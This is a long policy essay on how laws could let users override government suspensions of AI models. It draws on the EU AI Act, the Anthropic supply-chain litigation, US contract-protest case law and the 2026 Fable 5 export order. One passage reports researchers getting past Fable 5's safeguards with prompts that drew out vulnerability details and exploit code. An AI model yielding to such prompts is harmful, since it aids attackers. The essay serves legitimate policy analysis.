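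In both European procedures, the national authority's decision stands if no one objects within the deadline, which is 15 days for an authorisation under Article 46 and three months for a restriction under Article 79. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary's order likewise stays in place if the secretary never answers. A legislature that worries more about careless overrides than about slow ones could make overrides alone lapse unless they are approved, just as a Treasury order under the British central-bank law lapses unless Parliament approves it.

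*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 46 unchanged but delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the provider's duty to put a system through the conformity assessment. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until they apply, authorities will have little reason to grant derogations from the assessment under Article 46.

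The Omnibus also changed who supervises some of the most widely used systems. The Commission's AI Office now alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both, with exceptions where a specialised regulator is in charge. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. For systems under its supervision, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including withdrawal and recall.

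Organisations that use such a system but don't belong to the developer's group remain under national supervision. If the model in the invented case reached customers through the developer's own chatbot, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while national authorities would supervise the hospitals. An override might then need both to agree. The Commission would also no longer be an outside check on the suspension, because its own office would have imposed it. Anyone seeking an independent review would have to go to the EU courts.

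### Courts and the ban on Anthropic products

Courts have already decided whether users could keep an AI product that a government had ordered them to stop using. In negotiations with the US Defense Department, Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave some of them six months to do so. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the department made designations under two statutes and that Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March.

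One of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, governs military procurement. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Source of risk in the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the designation | 8 April: the judges refused to pause the designation |
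| Ruling on the merits | 27 August: the judge set the designation aside permanently | 25 September: the judges upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The California injunction, like the stay in the Perplexity case, had an effect close to that of an override. It also blocked the president's directive to the agencies. Harris and Cho report that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, put Anthropic back on its AI platform and its list of approved contracts. In Washington, the judges refused to pause the FASCSA designation while the case continued, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). The Defense Department could therefore go on removing Claude.

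The rulings on the merits depended mainly on the wording of the statutes and on constitutional rights. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not the saboteur that section 3252 describes. FASCSA is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that, whatever its motive, Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks.

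Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

None of this depended on how badly a particular office needed Claude. American judges weigh irreparable harm and the public interest when deciding whether to suspend an order temporarily, so a user's emergency can count at that stage, but the lawsuit itself is about whether the order is lawful. If the 10 hospitals' regulator had followed the law, a court would have little basis for helping the hospitals unless the statute required it to consider their need.

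Courts can also act too late to help. The California judge took 17 days to grant interim relief and 171 days to reach a final ruling. The D.C. Circuit refused interim relief after 30 days and ruled on the merits after 200. The Defense Department had ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended around the beginning of September. Even if Anthropic had won in Washington on 25 September, most of the department's users should already have switched to other products, except any with an exemption under a separate Pentagon memorandum.

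The split result left Claude available to some federal users and not to others. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the FASCSA restrictions as binding despite the California ruling. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, "the government only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved. A drafter can avoid this problem by giving the override body authority over every suspension of the same use, regardless of which statute authorised the suspension. Otherwise a hospital could win its case against the health regulator and still be barred from using the model by a trade department's order.

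The dispute continued into late autumn. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### A vote of the legislature

An elected assembly has the best claim to decide that an emergency justifies accepting a known danger, but it is poorly suited to deciding individual applications. Members would have to judge technical evidence in public, perhaps including details of a fault that attackers could exploit. They would also hear from constituents who work for the developer. If the assembly isn't sitting, the hospitals may have to wait for it to return.

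In the United States, Congress can't reserve a power to overrule an AI suspension by a vote alone. The Supreme Court ruled out such powers in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when it struck down a statute that let one house of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision to suspend a deportation. Congress would have to pass a bill, which a president who supported the suspension would probably veto. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

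A legislature can be more useful after an official has granted an override. It can use evidence from the first weeks to vote on whether a long override should continue, and members can question the official who granted it. This makes politicians accountable for a lasting override without requiring the legislature to make the urgent decision.

### Treaty clauses

Governments might one day agree with each other to suspend AI systems, and arms control treaties show how such agreements usually handle emergencies. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice that explains what the events are.

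Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that wants to withdraw decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at stake. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and declared in January 2003 that it would leave the next day, counting the earlier notice towards the required three months. The United States used a similar clause, with six months' notice, to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The other parties could not prevent either withdrawal.

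A withdrawal clause is a bad substitute for an override. It frees the state from every obligation in the treaty, although the emergency may concern a single system in a few hospitals. The obligations also continue during the notice period, which is when the hospitals need help. A government in that position might break the treaty quietly, or give notice and never return. A clause modelled on the escape clauses in trade agreements would let it temporarily set aside one obligation while remaining a party. The other governments would need to know which system was running, where and for how long, to tell an emergency exception from cheating.

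Published plans for international AI agreements tend to include exceptions from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but preserve access to safe, existing AI applications. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere except in a single institution that the member states would run together. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

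These are all exemptions, and they help only users the negotiators anticipated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limits on training would not affect a hospital that already ran a safe system. If that system later proved unsafe, the hospital would fall outside the exception and would ask for an override.

### Giving the power to the body that suspended

A regulator that has suspended a model knows more about the fault than anyone else except perhaps the developer. It can tell which uses are likely to trigger the fault and what precautions would help. A minister or court would have to ask the regulator for this information, which takes time. The regulator must also enforce the suspension, which is easier if it knows who has permission to keep using the model.

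It may also be faster. The US Commerce Department removed its export controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June 2026, 18 days after imposing them, although this was a lifting rather than an override. Neither court in the Anthropic litigation reached a final ruling nearly as quickly. But the California judge granted interim relief in about the same time, so an outside body can also act quickly if it can make provisional decisions.

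The main objection is that the regulator would be judging its own work. Granting an override may look like an admission that the original order was too broad. In the FASCSA litigation, according to Anthropic's petition as reported by The Vanguard USA, the majority treated procedural shortfalls before the designation as harmless because a fuller process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If that is true, he would probably have refused an override too, whatever evidence came with the application. The Kill Switch Act has the same weakness, since it sends the developer's petition back to the secretary who made the order.

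A regulator could also err in the other direction and approve nearly every medical request. If a patient dies after a hospital loses its model, the family and the press know whom to blame, but the harm from keeping one more account open may be hard to trace, so officials may fear the death more.

An official who holds both powers can also bargain with them. Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". An official who could also grant overrides might offer one in return for a concession that had nothing to do with safety. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicts that the government is "far more likely" to misuse the power in the Kill Switch Act, or create new problems with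 it, than to stop an emergency in time. No one has used that power yet, but the Anthropic ban gives some reason to take the risk of misuse seriously.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this risk in June 2026, while his company was suing the government. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. Qualified third parties, either a government agency or private bodies under government inspection, would do the testing. The power would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The essay also called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but did not specify them.

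Amodei has an obvious interest in limiting what officials can do to his company, but the limits make sense regardless. Officials could not have used a power confined to those four dangers to impose a ban over contract terms. The Defense Department could still have stopped buying Claude under procurement law.

His limits would do less to prevent favouritism in overrides. Suppose the regulator suspends two developers' models for the same dangerous fault, and both suspensions are well within the four categories. If a minister then restores access only for customers of the developer that supports the government, the harm comes from the override. Third-party testing offers some protection if the override body must work from the same assessment as the regulator and explain any departure from it. The body would then find it hard to approve one model and refuse another with an identical result.

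Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei suggests that a legal review panel or the courts might hold an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, so that the people who command them are not the only ones who can halt them. The same reasoning favours giving different bodies the power to suspend a system and the power to override the suspension, although the comparison is imperfect because wrongly restarting a dangerous system can do more harm than wrongly stopping one. The reasoning also weighs against letting users approve their own overrides, which is roughly what happens under the OMB waivers, where the deciding officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system.

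In the first hours of an emergency, the regulator's knowledge of the fault matters most, and an outside body could do little except ask for its advice. After a week or two, the outside body has had time to read the evidence, and higher stakes have made self-judgment and bargaining more dangerous. A sensible statute would therefore let the suspending regulator grant a short override to users who apply directly, and require a separate tribunal or minister to approve anything longer. The override would lapse if that second body did not decide in time. Users refused by the regulator should be able to go to the second body immediately, since they have the most reason to doubt that the regulator will change its mind. Courts could still check that both bodies had followed the law.

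## Writing the criteria for an override

The regulator that grants a short override and the tribunal or minister that extends it should apply the same written tests. Otherwise the 10 hospitals could get opposite answers on the same facts. A general standard such as "the public interest" is too loose, since nearly every applicant can claim to serve it. Five narrower tests would exclude most weak requests, and an applicant should normally have to pass them all:

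1. Harm: the suspension will soon cause serious harm if it continues to bind the applicant.
2. Alternatives: the applicant has no workable way to prevent that harm without the model.
3. Balance: the expected benefit of the use is greater than the expected harm from the fault that led to the suspension.
4. Safeguards: precautions against that fault are working before the use restarts.
5. Origin: the applicant did not create the emergency.

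This list is a proposal, but American judges have dealt with similar questions for decades in disputes over government contracts.

### How US agencies override a halted contract

A company that loses a competition for a US federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Under 31 U.S.C. § 3553, part of the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, a timely protest automatically halts the contract for up to 100 days while GAO decides. Before 1984, agencies often carried on with disputed contracts, so GAO's rulings came too late to change much.

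The agency can override the halt on its own authority. If it has already awarded the contract, the head of its contracting office must find in writing either that proceeding serves the country's best interests, or that "urgent and compelling circumstances" with a significant effect on national interests leave no time to wait for GAO's decision. Before the award, the agency can use only the urgency ground. It must notify GAO, but GAO can't reverse the override, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) explains. Only a court can, if the protester sues.

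The statute defines neither ground. A judge of the US Court of Federal Claims tried to fill the gap in *Reilly's Wholesale Produce v. United States* (2006). Shortly afterwards, Mason and Dean (2007) complained in *Living the Life of Reilly's* that agencies had no official guidance on overrides, and called for regulations.

In that case, the Defense Commissary Agency, which runs grocery shops for US military families, chose Four Seasons in August 2006 to supply fruit and vegetables to its shops in the Northeast. Reilly's, an existing supplier, protested, which halted the contract. The agency then gave Four Seasons an interim contract for the same work, to last about as long as the halt. When Reilly's protested again, the agency overrode the second halt that followed. It argued that families would otherwise lose access to fresh produce and that it would lose surcharge income, which it put at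 over $3 million a month.

Judge Francis Allegra blocked the interim contract. From earlier decisions he drew four factors that an agency must consider when it pleads urgency:

- whether significant harm will necessarily follow if the halt continues
- whether reasonable alternatives to an override exist
- how the possible costs of going ahead, including the cost if GAO later upholds the protest, compare with the benefits
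- how the override would affect competition and the integrity of the procurement system

He also ruled out two reasons: that the new contract is better than the old one, and that the agency would prefer to carry on.

Not all of his colleagues on the US Court of Federal Claims accepted the list of factors. In *PlanetSpace Inc. v. United States* (2009), Judge Robert Hodges declined to apply it because Congress had limited the court to the ordinary standards for reviewing agency decisions. He upheld NASA's override for contracts to supply the International Space Station. In *PMTech*, another judge praised the factors as "excellent guidance" but had reservations about their weight as precedent, according to extracts collected by Wifcon, a website on federal contracting. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the court, later remarked in *Safeguard Base Operations, LLC v. United States*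 (2019) that the factors do not bind the lower court and are not an indispensable part of an agency's reasoning. But that decision was nonprecedential and dismissed the appeal as moot, so the disagreement continued.

Agencies have reason to address the factors anyway. In a more recent case summarised by PubKGroup, a news service on government contracts, the court upheld an override for trainee housing at a federal law enforcement training centre. The agency's written findings covered its legal duties, existing capacity, alternative accommodation and the cost of delay. Whoever drafts an AI statute can avoid much of this argument by listing the factors in it.

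The two statutory grounds also have different records. Agencies overrode halts on awarded contracts 564 times in fiscal years 2001 to 2007 (between 49 and 125 times a year), according to figures that the Congressional Research Service obtained from GAO. They cited urgency 290 times and best interests 274 times. For fiscal year 2002, GAO (2003) reported that it upheld 2 of the 42 protests in which agencies had cited urgency and 6 of the 23 in which they had cited best interests. The numbers are small, and an upheld protest shows that the award was flawed but doesn't prove that the override was unjustified. Still, agencies that year went ahead with flawed awards proportionately more often under best interests, the vaguer ground, which is some reason to leave a general public-interest ground out of an AI statute.

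People outside government cannot easily update these figures. GAO (2004) left the override tables out of its next annual report, although agencies must still notify it of every override. Its report for fiscal year 2025 counts 1,688 cases filed but does not give the number of overrides (GAO (2025)).

A suspended AI model is more serious than a halted contract. Any timely protest halts the contract, even if the protest later fails, but the regulator in the invented case suspended the model because testers had found a real fault. If an agency needs strong reasons to override an automatic halt, an applicant should need at least as strong a case to override the suspension.

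### What each test excludes

The harm test excludes lost income, inconvenience and embarrassment. In *Reilly's*, the military buying office that had previously supplied the shops was reluctant to continue while it was cutting staff, because it feared for its reputation and didn't want to give departing employees false hopes. Allegra found neither concern weighty enough to justify an override. In *Supreme Foodservice GmbH v. United States* (2013), the US Court of Federal Claims looked for an immediate threat to health, safety or welfare and found none. *AT&T Corp v. USA* (2017), a case about the Census Bureau, acknowledges that a halt can delay the government, cost it money and be an annoyance, but treats the integrity of the system as the more important goal.

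A drafter should define "serious" by listing the harms that count, such as death, injury and the failure of an essential service. The grounds in Article 46 of the EU AI Act are wider, since they include protecting key industrial assets. "Soon" can mean before the applicant could arrange a substitute or before the suspension is likely to end, whichever comes first. If a hospital can work on paper for two weeks and the regulator expects to finish testing the repair in ten days, the hospital doesn't need an override yet.

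It is harder to decide what to compare the harm with. If a hospital claims that patients will die without a model it adopted a year ago, the fairer comparison is with the care it can provide now without the model, using the staff and equipment it still has. The regulator could argue that the hospital managed before it adopted the model, so the suspension only removes an improvement, but the hospital may since have dismissed the staff who did the work. The reasons for any such loss of capacity should be considered under the origin test.

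A workable alternative need not be as good as the suspended model. It might be another developer's model, an older version, manual work or help from a neighbouring organisation. Higher cost alone shouldn't rule it out. Applicants may also describe reluctance as inability. In *Reilly's*, the commissary agency claimed that the buying office was unable to keep supplying the shops because of staff cuts. About 28 employees faced redundancy, but only three or four had left when the office said it couldn't continue, and it was still supplying shops in other regions. Allegra concluded that the office was at best unwilling. He also objected that the commissary agency had never explored most other options.

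The balance test excludes requests in which the need is real but the danger to other people is greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital expects two more deaths over the next month without the model. If the model runs, its fault would cause 0.1 expected deaths among the hospital's own patients. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that attackers will take over the hospital's account and use the model to cause a disaster that kills 5,000 people, which adds 5 expected deaths. The override would prevent two expected deaths but cause 5.1, so the hospital should wait.

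If the hospital runs the model on an isolated network, the chance of a takeover might fall to 1 in 10,000. The expected harm would then be 0.6 deaths, and the request would pass. In practice, nobody is likely to know the chance this precisely. If plausible estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected harm ranges from 0.15 deaths to 50.1, and the calculation can't decide the request. The statute should then require the applicant to bear the uncertainty, because the possible harm is so much larger than the benefit. By comparison, the OMB standard allows a waiver when compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations, even without a finding that the benefit exceeds the risk.

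Safeguards have to address the fault that caused the suspension. In the invented case, testers found a way around the model's own safeguards, so training staff further in how to read its answers would not help much. An isolated network, a short list of permitted users and a filter outside the model might help. Safeguards also have to be working before the model restarts. A plan to install them within a month would leave patients and the public exposed during the part of the emergency when staff are busiest.

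The origin test excludes applicants who ignored warnings or made no reasonable preparations. Allegra attributed part of the commissary agency's difficulty to poor planning, since its timetable for changing suppliers left no time for protests. An applicant can also create an emergency by continuing disputed work. GAO describes an Air Force contract for satellite terminals that went to a company whose product didn't meet the stated requirements. A competitor's protest succeeded but was filed too late to stop work automatically, and the Air Force let the winner continue. It then refused to reopen the competition, citing the cost of ending the contract and the delay to national security work. GAO replied that the Air Force had made both problems worse by waiting more than a month to raise them. Similarly, a hospital that expands its use of a model during one override could cite its greater dependence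 when it asks for another.

Applied strictly, however, this test can harm people who did nothing to cause the emergency. Refusing an override to a badly managed hospital would hurt its patients more than its managers. If third parties are in danger, the override body should grant a request that passes the other four tests, and require the applicant to pay for the oversight and rebuild its backup. If only the applicant would suffer the loss, poor preparation should be enough for a refusal.

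Government applicants need a further rule, because courts have accepted urgency that came partly from government policy. NASA relied on presidential decisions about the space shuttle and on commitments to other countries. PlanetSpace objected that the president could change his policy, but Hodges called that possibility speculative. In the case about trainee housing, an executive order required the government to hire more agents, and the existing buildings could not take another 500 trainees a day. A ministry could likewise order an office to depend on an AI system and later present that dependence as an emergency, so the statute should treat the ministry and the office as a single applicant.

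### Who has to prove what

The applicant should have to prove its need, because it knows its own work best and the regulator has already justified the suspension. The applicant can't be expected to prove how dangerous the fault is, since the regulator and the developer may be the only ones who know the details. The regulator should therefore supply its assessment of the fault, and the applicant should show how its own use and precautions affect that risk.

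The applicant also has reason to exaggerate, so each part of its case needs a check from outside.

| Test | Evidence from the applicant | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Records of what the model did and what has gone wrong since it stopped | The health ministry, or the body that oversees power or water supply |
| Alternatives | Dated attempts to find a substitute, with any refusals | Competing suppliers, and similar organisations that stopped without asking |
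| Balance | A description of each use, its users and the people it affects | The regulator and the testers who found the fault |
| Safeguards | A working installation | An independent tester who tries to trigger the fault |
| Origin | Warnings received, backup plans and past decisions to remove older systems | The regulator's records of the warnings it sent |

In *Reilly's*, some of the most useful evidence on alternatives came from Dana Waters, who had overseen the military buying office's produce operations until he retired about a month before the override. He stated that the office could resume deliveries immediately through its existing suppliers, and other records supported him. At the hearing, the government's lawyer admitted that the government could obtain produce another way, with some delay. An override body for AI could look for similar witnesses, such as engineers at a competing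 supplier or at a hospital that had already switched to an alternative.

A hospital may not have time for full checks. For the first day or two, the regulator could accept a signed statement from a senior doctor, with penalties for false claims, and begin the outside checks at once. It should still insist on the safeguards, because a false claim about them could harm people far beyond the hospital.

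The burden of proof matters again if someone challenges an override in court. In December 2023, the US government overrode a halt on a contract to run a warehouse for the national stockpile of medicines and medical supplies. The existing contractor sued six days later, and within another eight days a judge found the override arbitrary. On appeal, the government argued that the contractor should also have had to prove the usual conditions for an injunction, such as irreparable harm. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States* (2026) because Congress had given protesters the halt without requiring them to prove these conditions, and adding that burden after an override would encourage the government to override more often. Once a court strikes down an override, the halt applies again.

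The same rule would suit AI suspensions. A challenger who shows that the override body ignored the evidence should not also have to prove that the model is about to hurt someone.

Finding someone to challenge an override may be harder. A losing bidder has money at stake and a lawyer who knows the deadline, but the people at risk from a hospital's override may not know it exists. A statute could let an independent safety body sue, or let the regulator sue if a minister granted the override over its objection.

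### The Pentagon memo on Anthropic's tools

The US Defense Department wrote criteria for exceptions to its ban on Anthropic's products. On 6 March 2026, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo telling military leaders to remove the products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only Davies could grant exceptions. They were available only for "mission-critical" work that directly served national security and that no other product could support. A unit that wanted an exception also had to submit a comprehensive plan for mitigating the risks and get it approved. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that the memo allowed approval only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". The memo calls these exceptions exemptions, but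 they work as overrides because each needs a later decision while the ban stands.

The wording covers alternatives and, in part, harm and safeguards. The published extracts don't require the benefit to exceed the risk, and they don't mention units that made themselves dependent on the suspended system. Being "mission-critical" can count both for and against an override. The memo told officials to prioritise removing Anthropic's products from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Those systems might have the strongest claim to an exception, but a failure there would also do the most damage. Officials therefore can't decide a request on the importance of the task without comparing benefit and risk.

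That comparison is difficult here because the ban arose from the dispute over Claude's terms of use, not from a failed safety test. The Pentagon insisted on using the technology for "all lawful purposes" and rejected Anthropic's limits, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). Davies's memo instead cited the risk that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities. A unit could address that risk with better security, but doing so would not change Anthropic's terms.

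The memo makes more sense if the danger is that Claude might refuse a task during an operation, because a unit could then keep a second model ready for the tasks that Claude refuses. This is close to the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning. But a mitigation plan can only be judged against a stated risk, so a suspension order should name the fault that an applicant has to guard against.

The availability of alternatives also changed over time. In March, according to CBS News, Anthropic was the only AI company with models running on the Pentagon's classified systems, and sources said the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. OpenAI had just signed a deal to provide a replacement. By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A unit with no alternative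 in March might therefore have had three by September.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper he expected "a flurry of waiver requests", partly because contractors would struggle to prove they had removed every trace of Anthropic's software. No exemption is publicly known. The press reports on the memo mention no duty to disclose one, so outsiders can't tell whether Davies refused every request, approved some quietly or received none.

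The department called Anthropic's products an unacceptable risk and made its contractors stop using them on defence work, so those contractors have good reason to ask whether it made exceptions for its own offices. The department might reply that it owes nobody an explanation for what it buys, but that would be a sufficient answer only if it had merely changed supplier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Judge Rita Lin's August ruling left the department free to stop using Claude itself.

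### Three requests from the invented case

One of the 10 hospitals uses the suspended model at night to read scan reports and alert doctors to likely strokes. It removed its older software two years ago and can't hire enough staff for another three weeks. The health ministry confirms that nearby hospitals are full and that delays are already endangering patients. A competing supplier says its product would take a month to install. The hospital can run a copy of the model on an isolated network, where the copy reads only reports in a fixed format. An independent tester tries to trigger the fault there and fails.

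The regulator should approve this request and require a new backup. The hospital was careless to remove its only backup, but refusing would harm its patients. The answer would be different if the hospital could reach the model only through the developer's public service, because attackers might then break into its account, and the benefit to stroke patients might no longer exceed the risk to everyone else.

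The second request comes from one of the 8 network operators. Intruders have broken into the computers of a regional power company, which wants the model to search its records for their activity and help write fixes. A blackout could begin within hours and endanger people who have never used the model. The national cybersecurity agency confirms the attack but says its team needs 12 hours to arrive. The company's staff have tried two other models, and both are too slow for records of this size.

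Here the emergency makes running the model more dangerous. If the company runs it on the compromised network, the intruders may gain access to it, use the known fault to get around its safeguards, and turn it against the company or someone else. The regulator should approve the request only if the company runs the model on clean machines that the intruders can't reach, and only until the agency's team can take over. Without such machines the company should wait for the team, even though the harm it faces is more urgent than the hospital's. If investigators later find that the company ignored security warnings, the regulator can penalise it then.

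One of the 6 commercial firms, an online retailer, is losing €200,000 a day because it relied on the suspended model to answer its customers. Its request fails the harm criterion because only money is at stake. It also fails the alternatives criterion, the main weakness in the commissary agency's case, because the retailer could hire a call centre or pay for a more expensive model.

Financial loss is better handled through a compensation fund than an override, even if the retailer would go bankrupt within a month and 300 people would lose their jobs. A drafter could reasonably choose to count such serious harm, but a government can lend the firm money or compensate it, and it can't compensate someone who has died. If the criteria included bankruptcy, the override body would also have to judge which firms were truly close to failing, and each firm would have an interest in looking weak. A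 firm whose collapse would cut off an essential supply, such as fluid for kidney dialysis, could still apply on behalf of the patients, with evidence from the hospitals it serves.

### When a rival moves ahead

A rival's progress shouldn't count as an emergency that justifies overriding a regulator's order, even though some developers' own policies on pausing refer to what their rivals do. A developer may argue that every week of suspension lets a competitor take its customers or overtake its technology, and a government may say the same about another country.

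Competition is always present in this industry, so if it were a ground for an override, applicants could invoke it on the first day of almost any suspension. The evidence would also be hard to check, because it would come from the applicant or from intelligence reports that the public couldn't see, and a rival's true position is often uncertain. If two governments had suspended models with the same fault, each could cite the other's override to justify its own, and both models could return to use without either developer repairing the fault.

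Supporters of such a ground can point out that a less careful rival may use its lead to cause harm. Defenders may need months of access to a strong model to find and repair weaknesses before an attack, and a rule that requires imminent harm would let them start too late. This objection is serious, but an emergency override is a poor answer to it because the need is foreseeable. The regulator can write an exemption for approved defensive work into the original order. If conditions later change and the suspension does more harm than good, the government should narrow or lift it after taking time to examine the evidence.

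If a rival's model is actually helping intruders shut down a power network, however, the network's operator can apply for an override because of the attack, and the override body can judge the request like any other. If the suspended developer complains that a competitor still sells a model with the same fault, the regulator can suspend that model too.

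## Limiting an override in scope and time

An applicant that passes the tests for an override has shown only that it needs the suspended model for particular work over a particular period. The override should therefore specify who may use the model, for what, and until when, rather than restore all the access the applicant had before the suspension.

An override that covers a whole organisation is usually too broad. A hospital may have thousands of staff with accounts, and if attackers can exploit the fault through any account, each extra one adds risk. The hospital that wants the model for spotting strokes needs it only for scan reports at night, so the regulator could limit the override to the dozen people on the rota for that work.

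Limiting the tasks is harder, because a general-purpose model will respond to almost any request. The stroke hospital avoids this by giving the model only reports in a fixed format. A developer can also filter requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and passed blocked requests to a less capable model. Users still got an answer, but the classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

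Monitoring shows whether users keep to the limits. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to defeat the safeguards, and acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this caused real problems with customers. Hospitals would object more strongly, because their logs would contain patient records. The logs could stay at the hospital, where an inspector could read them. The override should also list the events that end it immediately, such as a login by someone who isn't on the rota. Otherwise the hospital and the regulator will argue about each event while the model keeps running.

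### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models is an example of officials improvising these limits. Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

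At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, was among the users affected.

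Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that certain exports need a licence. He relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), treating a model as a controlled item and treating remote access as an export were both new. The Commerce Department's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had put remote use of cloud software outside export controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

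The two sides disagreed about how serious the fault was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's position that Amazon had raised a real concern and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously. Anthropic replied on 12 June that it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on that basis would set a standard that stopped nearly all new releases. It first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, when it said that every model it had tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. But the government did not publish its reasons when it made the order, according to Just Security, a law and policy website, so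 outsiders had little to compare with the company's account.

Four members of the House of Representatives asked for those reasons on 18 June. One of them was Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), they asked Lutnick 12 questions, including whether other models had the same capability, what criteria he would use to restore access, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

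On that day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, but the passages journalists quoted don't describe them. According to Axios, he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Neither outlet mentions an expiry date.

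This second letter was an override because Anthropic still needed a licence to serve foreign nationals outside the listed organisations. Lutnick could also have put any listed organisation back under the ban by deleting its name, although Nextgov calls the letter a partial lifting and it felt like one to those organisations. He overrode the order only for foreign nationals, since the order had never barred Americans. American staff had lost Mythos 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from their foreign colleagues. Once the listed organisations' foreign staff had permission, Anthropic could reopen whole accounts without checking nationality.

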